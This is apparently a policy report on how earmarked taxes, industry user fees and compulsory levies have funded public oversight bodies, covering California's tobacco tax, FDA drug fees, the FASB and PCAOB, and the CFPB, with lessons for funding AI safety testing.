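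Caroline Fichtenberg and Glantz came closer to measuring the effect of the diversions. Abadie and colleagues report that the pair estimated Proposition 99 sped up the yearly fall in sales by 2.72 packs a person between 1989 and 1992, but by only 0.67 packs between 1993 and 1997, after the cuts. The timing fits the claim that the education money mattered. However, the pair compared California with the rest of the country, where states such as Massachusetts were starting similar programmes in those years. Those programmes would have narrowed the gap between California and the other states even if California had cut nothing.

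### The settlement that reserved nothing

In November 1998 the largest tobacco companies agreed to pay most US states about $206 billion to settle lawsuits over the cost of treating smokers. The agreement let each state spend its share as it liked. *Kentucky receives $94.4M tobacco settlement, but prevention funding lags* (lexingtonky.news) reports that Kentucky directs none of its settlement money specifically to preventing smoking or helping smokers quit. In California, only 13 of the 62 local governments that had received settlement money by early 2001 had put any of it into tobacco control.

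In fiscal 2026 the states are spending $728.6 million of their $21.7 billion in tobacco revenue on prevention, or 3.4 per cent, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Broken Promises to Our Children*. The campaign's chart *Total FY2026 State Tobacco Prevention Spending vs. State Tobacco Revenue* puts settlement revenue at $7 billion, tobacco tax revenue at $14.7 billion and the CDC's recommended prevention spending at $3.3 billion.

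The 3.4 per cent figure is a slightly unfair measure of the settlement, because it also counts revenue from taxes that states never promised to spend on prevention. But even if all the prevention money came from the settlement, it would be only about 10 per cent of the year's payments. Another of the campaign's charts, *Total State Tobacco Prevention Spending*, shows that the states' combined spending fell from $749.7 million in 2002 to $456.7 million in 2012. They still spend less than in 2002, even before adjusting for inflation.

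The largest increase in the national total since 2012 was $230 million, in fiscal 2018. Money from a new Californian tax of $2 a pack began to reach the state's anti-smoking programme that year. *Tobacco policy coverage in California jurisdictions before and after enactment* reports that voters approved the tax in 2016. Much of the national increase therefore probably came from another earmarked tax in California. Although legislators diverted some of the earmarked money, the earmark still did more for prevention than a far larger sum without one.

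### When the tax works and the money runs out

A tax on smoking raises less as people smoke less. By 2000, if the estimate of 26 packs per person is right, the fall in sales was costing Proposition 99's accounts about $6.50 per Californian, or some $220 million a year. Inflation has further reduced the value of the revenue, because the tax is fixed at 25 cents a pack and prices have more than doubled since 1989.

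Some of this decline does no harm, because a state with fewer smokers has fewer people to help quit. But a television advertisement costs the same however many smokers see it. Each new tobacco tax also reduces sales, which lowers revenue from the older ones. The 50-cent tax that voters approved in 1998 required its new fund to repay Proposition 99's education and research programmes for this loss, according to the text First 5 California publishes.

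A tax on a growing industry would not have this problem. The proposed taxes on AI firms, for instance, would pay for making AI safer, and AI use could keep rising even if that work succeeded. The form of the tax would still matter, because a fixed charge loses value with inflation, as California's has, while a percentage of sales rises with prices and the size of the industry.

Growth could make the money harder to protect, however. The first state budget to include Proposition 99 money contained 18 months of revenue, about $900 million, and health groups and state agencies were still proposing rival plans for the education share. So much uncommitted money attracted groups with no particular interest in reducing smoking. A tax on a fast-growing industry could offer such groups a larger sum every year. It would also give legislators a reason to want the industry to keep growing, even when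 the safety programme recommended delaying a product.

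## Drug-company fees for the US Food and Drug Administration

American drug companies pay user fees, which are charges for a government service that firms need, to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that decides which medicines they may sell. In return, the FDA promises to decide on new drugs by set deadlines. The companies want to keep paying, whereas tobacco companies fought the tax that funded California's anti-smoking programme. The arrangement began in 1992, and reviews have become much faster since then. But for the first ten years, the FDA could not use any of the fee money to monitor drugs after they went on sale.

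### The bargain of 1992

A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA has examined the evidence that it is safe and effective. Drugs approved between 1990 and 1992 had waited an average of 31 months, according to the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*. The FDA was short-staffed and cautious, as the economist Mary Olson explains in *How Have User Fees Affected FDA*. Officials can expect angry headlines if they approve a dangerous drug, but few people hear about patients who die while a good drug awaits approval.

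Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, drug companies pay for more reviewers and the FDA commits to a timetable. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) describes the law as a bargain between the FDA, Congress and interest groups, including patients who wanted new treatments sooner. The FDA aimed to decide on 90 per cent of applications within six months for "priority" drugs, which promise an important improvement on existing treatments, and within 12 months for others. After 1997, the 12-month deadline fell to ten months.

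Delay cost the companies far more than the fee did. They could earn nothing from a drug before approval, and its patent kept running during the review. For a drug that makes a profit of $365 million a year, or $1 million a day, the present fee of about $4.6 million is worth paying if it brings approval five days sooner. No company can leave the others to pay, because each needs a review of its own product.

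Drug companies had opposed earlier fee proposals because they expected the money to replace the FDA's appropriations from Congress. The Act therefore lets the FDA collect fees only if Congress keeps those appropriations at or above a base year's level, adjusted for inflation. The FDA must also spend a minimum amount of its appropriations on drug reviews. California's Proposition 99 had a similar rule against replacing existing spending, which the governor tried to evade within a year. The federal rule is harder to evade because the fees stop if Congress breaks it.

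But it guarantees only a minimum, so fees can pay for most of the growth. The National Academies reported that fees supplied 42.5 per cent of the FDA drug centre's $518 million budget in fiscal 2006. By fiscal 2014 they paid for more than 60 per cent of the centre's spending on drug reviews, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills (2014). The two shares are not directly comparable, since the first includes work other than reviews. In 2002 Congress's audit office found that the spending minimum had contributed to a fall in the share of money and staff going to the FDA's other work.

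### What companies pay now

A company that applies to sell a new drug in fiscal 2027 owes $4,600,753 if the application includes clinical data, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. This is 1.7 per cent less than the year before. Companies also pay a yearly fee for each approved product, which was just over $400,000 in fiscal 2025 (RAPS, *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees*). For 2027, the FDA expects a base of $1.515 billion in prescription drug fees, before adjusting for inflation and other factors. The firms the FDA regulates provide about half of its budget through these fees and separate ones for medical devices, generic drugs and other products.

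The FDA works out the total it needs first and then divides it among the payers. A fifth comes from applications and the rest from the yearly fees:

application fee = (20% of the revenue target) ÷ (expected number of full application fees)

If the target were just the $1.515 billion base, application fees would have to raise $303 million, or about 66 full fees. Lachman Consultants' *PDUFA User Fees Announced for 2027* (2026) suggests that the fee may have fallen because of cuts to FDA staff or because companies have been submitting more applications that require a fee. The second explanation seems to fit better, since the base rose by almost 6 per cent.

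This method removes one obvious route to regulatory capture, because the FDA does not raise its revenue target by approving more drugs, and a company pays the application fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, said in a 2026 interview for BioSpace's *Rare disease reform, CMC risk, reshoring US trials top of mind* that the fee "buys timely reviews and more FDA reviewers" but "does not buy yes". The deadlines could still affect decisions if officials approve some drugs before they have finished assessing them.

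### Faster reviews and the rush before a deadline

Average review times fell from 31 months for drugs approved in 1990–92 to under 17 months for those approved in 1996–2001. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) gives the current median as 12 months for standard drugs and eight for priority drugs. The Chamber is a business lobby that wants Congress to renew the fees. Medians are also usually lower than averages when a few reviews take very long, but that difference is too small to explain the improvement.

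It is less clear how much the deadlines contributed to the faster reviews. The FDA's drug centre employed 1,041 people in 1981 and 2,395 in 2005, and more reviewers would have sped up the work even without deadlines. In a passage quoted by Psychiatric Times, the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his co-authors Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn argued that relying "more on staffing and less on deadlines" would be as efficient and less risky.

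A study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008 found that drugs approved just before an FDA deadline had a 14 per cent chance of later being withdrawn for safety reasons or receiving a black-box warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label. The chance for other drugs was 3 per cent. The FDA could not reproduce these numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, and one of its officials pointed out that the vast majority of approvals came at or just before the deadline. Janet Woodcock, the agency's drug chief, said it would not approve a drug "if we are not ready" (CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*).

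Carpenter rechecked the data and admitted that his team had left out four or five black-box warnings, but said that the FDA had missed many as well. He also put his raw data online. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected rates as 15 per cent for 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5 per cent for 226 others. Those rates represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, and a handful of corrections had reduced the ratio between them from almost five to three.

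In their 2012 study, Carpenter and three co-authors first examined the timing of approvals. For 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008, they estimated the chance that a drug still awaiting approval would be approved in each month of its review. Under the six-month deadline for priority drugs, this chance was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had dropped to about a twelfth of its peak. Approvals of standard drugs bunched in the twelfth month while the deadline was 12 months, then in the tenth after it was cut to 10. Approvals did not bunch this way before 1992, so the deadlines evidently affected when the FDA made decisions.

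The researchers then followed 337 drugs approved from 1993 onwards. They compared the odds of later trouble, where p is its probability:

odds = p ÷ (1 − p)

Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, compared with other drugs. If 5 per cent of the other drugs received a black-box warning, about 15 per cent of those approved near a deadline would have received one. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that the rush might harm the final stage of a review, when officials settle the wording of warnings and plan how to manage a drug's risks.

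Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, disputed the safety results, saying that the data contained clear errors and the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. After they corrected both, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also answered the 2008 study, so the agency's side had a reputation to defend, as Carpenter's did.

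The evidence that approvals bunch before deadlines is much stronger than the evidence that bunching makes drugs less safe. Drugs that raise hard questions may take longer to review and so be approved closer to the deadline, and they might have caused more safety problems on any timetable. Withdrawals are also so rare that reclassifying a few drugs can change the result.

### Whether the extra speed was worth it

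Mary Olson (2008), in *The risk we bear*, studied the length of reviews rather than their distance from a deadline, using 310 drugs that the FDA approved between 1990 and 2001. Doctors and patients had reported 96,751 serious reactions to these drugs within two years of approval, including 17,797 deaths. She adjusted for differences such as how many people took each drug, what illnesses they had and how novel the drug was. A review ten months shorter was associated with 12 per cent more serious reactions and 11 per cent more deaths. Average review times fell by about 14 months, which by her estimate implies roughly 17 per cent more serious reactions. The fees themselves made little difference once she accounted for speed, which is some evidence against the idea that reviewers were lenient with the companies that paid them.

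Faster drug review can harm more people through side effects and still save lives, because patients get good drugs earlier. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, tried to measure both effects using drug sales, review times and withdrawals. They estimated that the fee law was worth $7 billion to $11 billion to producers and $7 billion to $20 billion to consumers, with a health gain equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from side effects at no more than 56,000 years, assuming that the law was responsible for every withdrawal since it took effect and that no patient had benefited from the withdrawn drugs. Even with the lowest estimate of the health gain, the law would have saved a net 84,000 years of life.

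The figure for losses may be too low despite these seemingly very cautious assumptions, because it relied on side effects reported to the FDA, and most go unreported. For example, Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues used the records of a Californian health insurer to estimate in 2005 that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease. If 44 per cent of those patients died, each losing 16 years of life, even the lower estimate means a loss of more than 600,000 years, about twice the largest gain that Philipson and his co-authors calculated for the whole law.

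The fees can be blamed for only part of this loss. The FDA might well have approved Vioxx even after a longer review, because the first trial that clearly showed the danger did not report results until 2000. Speed may have mattered, though, because a review as long as the early-1990s average might still have been under way then. But much of the harm came after 2000, when the FDA already had the trial's results. The FDA and Merck did not agree on a new label until April 2002, and the drug stayed on sale for more than two years after that. Quicker action after approval could have prevented many of those deaths without delaying any other medicine.

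### The work that early fees could not buy

The FDA has much more power over a company waiting for approval than over one that already has it. The National Academies explained that before 2007, an agency worried about a drug on the market could withdraw approval or try to persuade the manufacturer to act. Withdrawing approval was often too drastic, and persuasion was slow. The fee law made this imbalance worse by adding money for reviews but not for work after approval.

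| Law | What fees could pay for | Related changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Reviews of new drugs | First deadlines |
| 1997 | Reviews of new drugs | Standard deadline shortened to ten months |
| 2002 | Reviews, and monitoring of newly approved drugs for up to three years | |
| 2007 | Reviews, and monitoring for as long as a drug is on sale | FDA could order safety studies, label changes and plans to manage risks |

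Companies could defend the early limit on principle by arguing that they should pay for drug reviews, which were a service to them, and that taxpayers should pay for monitoring, which benefited the public. This argument fits the theory of public goods fairly well, but the theory also predicts that nobody will press very hard for taxpayers to fund their share. A manufacturer had little to gain from monitoring, which could reduce its sales, much as research on back surgery threatened surgeons' income. The National Academies found that the drug centre's growth had gone largely into shortening reviews and related work, such as meetings with companies, rather than into the full range of skills it needed.

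The fee authority was due to expire in 2007, three years after Merck withdrew Vioxx. Congress used the renewal to remove the time limit on monitoring and to set aside an extra $225 million in fees for drug safety over five years. The Vioxx scandal created pressure for reform, and the deadline gave Congress a bill it had to pass. The FDA's new powers did not fix every problem with safety monitoring. Mezher (2017), in *FDA Disputes Article Highlighting Lackluster Oversight of Postmarketing Studies*, describes a paper arguing that the FDA was doing too little to make companies complete the studies it had ordered, a claim the agency disputed.

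The FDA's total income kept rising through the 1990s, so the lack of money for monitoring did not show in its overall budget.

### Negotiating with the payers

Congress must pass a new law to renew the fees every five years, and has done so six times. Before each renewal, the FDA and the industry negotiate what the money will pay for and which targets the agency must meet. Congress then usually writes the deal into law. Holland & Knight's *FDA User Fee Act Reauthorization* (2026) calls the legislation "must pass" because the agency would otherwise lose much of its funding. Funding for drug reviewers is therefore much more secure than funding for staff at CAISI, whose budget depends on an annual appropriation.

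The present law expires on 30 September 2027. The two sides finished negotiating in May 2026, and the FDA published their draft in August. Mondaq's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026) says the agency must consider public comments and send its recommendations to Congress by 15 January 2027. The new terms would run until 2032.

One disagreement shows the influence of the companies that pay the fees. The Trump administration wanted companies to run their first human trials of new drugs in the United States, and the FDA proposed a $10 million penalty for those that ran them abroad. BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026) reports that by April the penalty had become a $2 million fee reduction for companies that held these trials in the United States. The August draft kept the idea of an incentive. The change has little to do with whether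 drugs are safe, and a reward may be the better policy, but the industry took part in the negotiations and turned a proposal to raise its fees into one that could lower them.

Patients and consumers had a weaker position. The FDA consulted their representatives in separate meetings, and its published minutes (FDA, 2026) show that the seventh lasted half an hour and came after negotiations with the industry had ended. Its purpose was to confirm this and explain how the public could still comment. Some patient groups want faster approval as much as companies do, so they would not always have opposed the industry if they had been in the negotiations. People whom an unsafe drug will harm in five years' time are hard to organise.

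The fees seem to have given drug companies more influence over the FDA's timetable and priorities than over its approval decisions. Calling the whole arrangement regulatory capture would go too far, because patients gained from faster reviews, the FDA can still reject a drug, and Congress overrode the industry's preferences after the Vioxx withdrawal.

### What this means for AI testing

Drug companies pay because they cannot sell without approval. CAISI's tests are voluntary, so a developer that disliked a testing fee, or expected an embarrassing result, could decline to be tested. CAISI might still persuade some companies to pay for expertise they cannot buy elsewhere, but it would have a reason to keep those customers happy.

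If Congress required AI models to pass a test before release, delays would cost developers money, giving them the same motive as drug companies to fund more testers. They would also have the same reasons to bargain for short deadlines and leave monitoring after release to somebody else. That monitoring may matter even more for AI than for drugs, because a pill keeps the same ingredients after approval, while a developer can alter a model or connect it to new tools. A fee law could cover monitoring from the start, rather than only after a failure like Vioxx.

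The rule that Congress must maintain its own funding would transfer less well. The FDA already had a large appropriation to protect in 1992. A similar rule based on CAISI's present budget would guarantee about $10 million a year.

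## Paying for accounting standards and audit inspections

Companies listed on US stock markets must pay levies that fund two public goods: a common set of accounting rules and inspections of the firms that audit their accounts. The inspection levy came to $306 million in 2026, about 30 times CAISI's annual budget. Congress does not vote on it each year, but the federal stock market regulator has to approve it, and the levy fell by almost a fifth that year under pressure from the regulator.

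### The fight over stock options

Investors can compare companies only if the companies all measure profit in the same way. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, has legal authority to set accounting rules. Since 1973 it has left most of this work to a private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB). For its first 30 years, the FASB relied partly on donations from people its rules affected. About a third of its budget came from accounting firms, their professional association and some 1,000 companies, according to the magazine CFO. *FASB Finally Finds Freedom at 40*, a column by two accounting professors in Accounting Today, says that companies at one time supplied most of the money.

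In June 1993 the FASB proposed a new rule on employee stock options. An option is the right to buy a company share later at a fixed price. If the fixed price is $50 and the share rises to $80, the employee gains $30 at the other shareholders' expense, because the company sells an $80 share for $50. Under a rule from 1972, companies recorded no cost if the fixed price was at least the market price on the day they granted the option.

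Suppose a company earns $100 million before paying its managers. If it pays them $10 million in cash, it reports a profit of $90 million. Under the old rule, if it gave them options worth $10 million instead, it could report $100 million. The FASB wanted the company to report $90 million in both cases, although for the first three years the company would only have had to disclose the cost of the options in the notes to its accounts.

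The campaign against the rule began before the FASB published it. The SEC Historical Society's *"Worthless" Stock Options* describes more than 500 letters, protest rallies in Silicon Valley and a joint letter of concern from the six largest accounting firms, whose clients included many of the objecting companies. Opponents argued that options cost the company no cash and that nobody could measure their value reliably. They also said lower reported profits would make it harder for young companies to raise money.

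The accounting professors Patricia Dechow, Richard Sloan and Amy Sweeney tested that last claim and reported the results in strategy+business' *Stock-Based Compensation and the Cost of Capital*. They found that the 348 companies that had written to the FASB to oppose the rule were among the most cash-rich in the country. These companies also paid their top executives more than similar companies did, and paid more of it in options. On average, a top executive received 709 options for every one that went to a lower-level employee, compared with 438 at the similar companies. Share prices did not fall on news of the proposal, even at technology companies.

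The evidence from share prices is weak, because investors may have expected the rule to fail. The evidence on pay fits Olson's theory well. Executives had a concentrated interest in keeping the cost of their options out of the accounts, while the benefit of clearer accounts was spread among millions of shareholders. The executives could also lobby at the shareholders' expense.

Senator Joe Lieberman of Connecticut introduced a bill to override the rule. The FASB's chairman, Dennis Beresford, said the bill would effectively put the board out of business. In May 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a non-binding resolution urging the FASB to drop its plan. It also voted almost unanimously for a second resolution, that Congress should respect the FASB's independence. In a letter, Beresford (1994) thanked Senator Carl Levin for the second resolution and argued that accounting rules should not favour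 one industry over another.

The FASB gave up in December 1994 and voted 5 to 2 to require only a footnote, according to Wood LLP's *FASB Harsh Option Cost Rule Reversed*. Board members admitted yielding to political pressure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Other News* (1994).

The FASB's reliance on donations made it easier to threaten. Opponents talked of cutting its funding, according to a later article in CFO. General Electric's finance chief, a trustee of the foundation that oversaw the FASB, wanted executives at companies that used options to exchange ideas on the subject, according to *Employee stock option follies*. But Lieberman's bill and the loss of the SEC's support were probably more dangerous than the loss of donations. Arthur Levitt, the SEC's chairman, had defended the FASB but then advised it to retreat, advice he later called "the biggest mistake I made". A guaranteed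 income would not have protected the FASB from a law that took away its authority.

In 2003, after accounting frauds at several large companies, the FASB tried again to require companies to deduct the cost of options. Nearly 300 had already begun or promised to do so voluntarily. *Accounting Rulemakers Get Support from Senate* (Accounting Today, 2004) reports that the House passed a bill to delay the rule in July 2004, but the SEC now supported the FASB, and the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee opposed interference. The FASB issued the rule that December, ten years after it had backed down. A compulsory levy had by then replaced the donations, but it is hard to say how much the levy helped, because the frauds had also changed what politicians were willing to defend.

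### A levy shared out by market value

The best known of those scandals began in 2001 with the collapse of Enron, an energy company that had been hiding debts and exaggerating its profits. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work.

American auditors largely regulated themselves at the time, and accounting firms reviewed one another's work. In *Oversight Auditor Independence and Financial Reporting Issues*, GAO, Congress's audit office, called the system broken in 2002 and noted that it depended on voluntary contributions from the industry. The Senate Banking Committee's *Public Company Accounting Reform and Investor Protection Act of 2002* records testimony that earlier attempts to oversee auditors had run into trouble when donors withheld their money.

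In July 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Any firm that audits a company listed in the United States must register with the PCAOB, which can fine the firm or bar it from such work. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and most others at least once every three years. Its inspectors choose which of a firm's audits to examine, and they also check how the firm controls the quality of its work.

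The Act also gave the PCAOB and the FASB a levy each. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* sets the formula for dividing it:

company's share = total due from listed companies × (company's average market value ÷ average market value of all paying companies)

In 2026 listed companies owed $280.3 million for the PCAOB, and stockbroking firms owed the other $25.7 million. The listed companies' share is split roughly in proportion to their value. If all the paying companies were worth $70 trillion in total, a company worth $7 billion would owe $28,030, or about $4 for every $1 million of its value, and one worth $700 billion would owe $2.8 million. Companies worth $75 million or less generally pay nothing, according to the PCAOB's *Accounting Support Fee*. The real calculation is a little more complicated because the law allows different rates for different classes of company, such as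 investment funds.

The formula prevents free riding because the law requires companies to pay. Shareholders bear the cost roughly in proportion to their benefit, since larger companies pay more and their shareholders have the most money at risk from false accounts. Audit firms pay only smaller registration and annual fees, so they have less to bargain with than drug companies do when the FDA's fees come up for renewal. The PCAOB also cannot raise its budget by imposing more fines, because the law reserves that money for accounting students' scholarships.

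### Who approves the budgets

The law exempts both levies from the appropriations process, but it gives the SEC more power over the PCAOB than over the FASB. The SEC must approve the PCAOB's budget and levy each year, whereas it only reviews the FASB's levy. The SEC also appoints the PCAOB's five members, and a 2010 Supreme Court decision allows it to remove them without giving a reason. The president chooses the SEC's commissioners, so a president who dislikes audit inspections can weaken them without asking Congress.

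Beresford warned of this risk in 2003, when he told CFO that the new system made the FASB more independent of business but perhaps less independent of politicians, because the SEC "could give them a hard time with their budget". His warning has applied better to the PCAOB. In March 2026 the SEC found the FASB's levy reasonable, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps FASB Accounting Fees Steady for 2026* (2026), two months after approving a much smaller levy for the PCAOB.

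The White House budget office has decided that a 2011 law on automatic federal spending cuts applies to the PCAOB, even though its levy is not legally public money. This withheld 5.7 per cent of the PCAOB's 2026 budget, or $20.6 million, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC approves PCAOB's 2026 budget with major cuts to spending*. The PCAOB could use $22.8 million withheld the year before, so the rule mainly delays its funding.

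### From abolition to a smaller budget

In 2025 House Republicans tried to close the PCAOB and move its work to the SEC, where inspections would have had to compete for money within the agency's appropriation. The House passed the measure in May, in the same budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws. In June the Senate parliamentarian, a non-partisan adviser on procedure, ruled that the measure did not belong in a budget bill. It would therefore have needed 60 votes in the Senate, and it did not become law.

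The Senate's rules saved the PCAOB from abolition. The levy did not protect it, because the House could vote to abolish both together. Opponents could act more easily through the SEC, where President Trump had appointed Paul Atkins, a long-standing critic of the PCAOB's salaries, as chairman. The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, left in July 2025, reportedly at Atkins's request.

In October 2025 the PCAOB proposed to cut its members' pay by 20 per cent, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026). An SEC order shows that the commission responded to the draft budget in November. In December the PCAOB adopted a final version that cut the chair's pay by 52 per cent and other members' pay by 42 per cent. The SEC approved that version in January 2026, so its formal vote shows little of the earlier pressure.

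The SEC (2026) put the PCAOB's 2026 budget at $362.1 million, 9.4 per cent less than in 2025. The cuts to board members' pay attracted most of the attention but accounted for only about $1.3 million of the $37.6 million reduction. The PCAOB expected to lose 47 of its 864 posts by the end of the year, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget board member salaries in historic move*.

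Later in January the SEC replaced all but one of the PCAOB's members. The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, had spent 40 years at EY, one of the largest firms the PCAOB inspects, before retiring in 2019. The SEC had also replaced most or all of the board after the changes of president in 2017 and 2021, so this kind of turnover has happened under both parties.

The new board asked the public whether to change its inspections, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026). Logothetis also told staff to draft a request for comment on a delayed rule about audit firms' quality control, and lawyers expected the board to ask which of the rule's requirements were unnecessary. *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reported in August that the PCAOB planned to close the office that represented investors. In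 November the PCAOB approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which the SEC still had to approve, according to *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026). That would be 12 per cent less than in 2025, before adjusting for inflation. The PCAOB has survived, but with a smaller budget and leaders chosen by a critic of its spending, much as Peltzman's theory would predict for a public good with powerful opponents.

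### Are the inspections worth what they cost?

Critics have some good arguments. The PCAOB's chair used to earn $672,676 a year, far more than the US president. The Senate Banking Committee wanted competitive salaries so that the PCAOB could hire experts from the firms it inspects, but this argument is stronger for inspectors than for board members. Atkins says the levy "functions as a tax", yet no elected official votes on it each year. Each company pays only a little, so none has much reason to question the total, which could allow waste to grow.

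The SEC could also discipline auditors, and perhaps inspect them, without a separate body. Moving the work to the SEC would save some administrative costs, but it would disrupt inspections and make them depend on annual appropriations. Congress avoided that kind of funding in 2002 to protect the inspectors' independence.

The PCAOB must keep its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. This gives firms a reason to improve, but it makes inspections less useful to investors, who cannot see which firms needed to. The PCAOB also had a serious security failure when former employees who had moved to the audit firm KPMG, and one who was still at the PCAOB but hoped to join KPMG, gave the firm confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. The episode also suggests that KPMG feared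 the inspections.

George Botic, the PCAOB's acting chair until early 2026, defended it as "a cost-effective means of protecting investors" in Accounting Today's *PCAOB to tighten budget in 2026*. The sums make this plausible. At its peak, Enron was worth more than $60 billion, nearly 200 times the annual levy. Its collapse cost the economy less than that, because some of the value had never existed and shareholders who sold early had gained at others' expense. But false accounts also direct investment into bad businesses, and inspections would need to prevent only a little of this to cover their cost.

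*Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Phillip Lamoreaux, 2016) provides some of the best evidence that inspections improve audits. Foreign companies that sell shares in the United States must use auditors registered with the PCAOB, but some governments refused to let its inspectors in. Lamoreaux therefore compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. He found no observable difference in the quality of the two groups' audits before inspections began. Afterwards, auditors open to inspection warned more often than the others that a client might go out of business, and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits.

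Lamoreaux's comparison is more convincing than comparing American audits before and after 2002, because many other rules changed that year. But it relies on indirect measures such as warnings, which a nervous auditor might issue too often. Countries that refused inspections may also have differed from the others in ways that began to matter only later. The results are good evidence that the possibility of an inspection makes auditors more careful, but they cannot show whether spending $400 million a year makes them much more careful than spending $350 million.

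### Auditors who depend on their clients

The 2002 law left one conflict of interest mostly in place, since a company still chooses and pays its own auditor. The Senate Banking Committee acknowledged that this was "arguably an inherent conflict". The auditor is supposed to protect investors, but an audit firm that gives a client bad news may lose the client. If that client pays $5 million a year in fees and an undetected mistake is unlikely to cost the firm anything, the firm can lose money by being honest.

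The committee thought consulting was the greater threat. The five largest accounting firms earned 22 per cent of their revenue from management consulting in 1988 and 50 per cent in 1999. Congress banned auditors from selling several kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and made independent directors, rather than managers, responsible for hiring auditors. Inspections then gave auditors another reason to be honest, but companies still pay for their own audits.

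A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a more radical change with pollution auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator. The factories chose and paid these auditors, just as American companies choose and pay their financial auditors.

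The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year trial with 473 factories. They randomly chose 233 to join the new system, and the others continued as before. For each factory in the new system, the regulator's partners chose an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technical staff revisited some factories to repeat the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their reports were accurate.

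Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of readings for particulate matter (soot and dust) broke the legal limit, but repeat measurements showed that the true figure was about 59 per cent. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the standard. Factories in the new system responded by cutting their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, roughly enough to move a typical factory from the 50th to the 42nd percentile. The heaviest polluters made most of the reductions.

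Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement cannot have come only from more honest people taking the new jobs. However, the researchers introduced the central pool, random assignment, repeat measurements and bonuses together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. If the repeat measurements caused most of the improvement, a country could get much of the benefit by inspecting auditors, as the PCAOB does, while still letting clients pay them.

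Financial audits would also be harder to reform this way, because two honest accountants may disagree about what a bank's loans are worth, whereas a second technician can repeat a measurement at a chimney. A randomly chosen auditor might also know little about banking, and would lose the knowledge gained from auditing the same company for several years. A regulator could reduce this problem by choosing at random among qualified firms and keeping each one for a few years, although only a handful of firms can audit the largest companies. People writing rules for paying AI auditors must also weigh random assignment against expertise, and tests of a model's behaviour are often easier to repeat than a judgement about a bank's loans.

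## The US consumer finance regulator and funding outside the yearly budget

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) enforces American laws against unfair lending, hidden charges and abusive debt collection. It gets its money from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, up to a legal limit. Congress does not vote on the sum each year, and no outside body has to approve it, unlike the levy for audit inspections, which the SEC must approve. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024. In 2025 Congress nearly halved the limit, and the CFPB's acting director declined to ask for more money.

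### How the money reaches the bureau

In response to the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) through the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act and put it in charge of 18 existing consumer laws. The benefits of this work are spread across many people. A borrower who pays a $30 fee she does not owe has little reason to follow lending policy, but a lender that collects the same fee from a million customers has $30 million at stake. In *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Association of America* (2024), Supreme Court Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson explained that Congress wanted to protect the CFPB from the risk that powerful firms it regulates would capture the yearly appropriations process.

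The formula, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Funding; penalties and fines*, originally limited the yearly draw to

maximum = 12% × (Federal Reserve's operating expenses in 2009) × (adjustment for rising pay)

The percentage started at 10 in fiscal 2011 and reached 12 in fiscal 2013. The adjustment follows changes in the pay and benefits of state and local government workers. Up to the maximum, the CFPB's director decides how much is "reasonably necessary" and the Federal Reserve must transfer it. In fiscal 2022 the maximum was about $734 million and the CFPB requested $641.5 million, roughly $2 per American. The CFPB may keep what it does not spend, and by September 2022 it had saved nearly $340 million, enough to run for about six months.

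Lenders don't pay fees to fund the regulator. The Federal Reserve, which funds it, earns most of its income from interest on securities and normally passes its surplus to the Treasury, so the cost falls on taxpayers in general. Lenders therefore can't bargain over the money as drug companies do over the FDA's fees.

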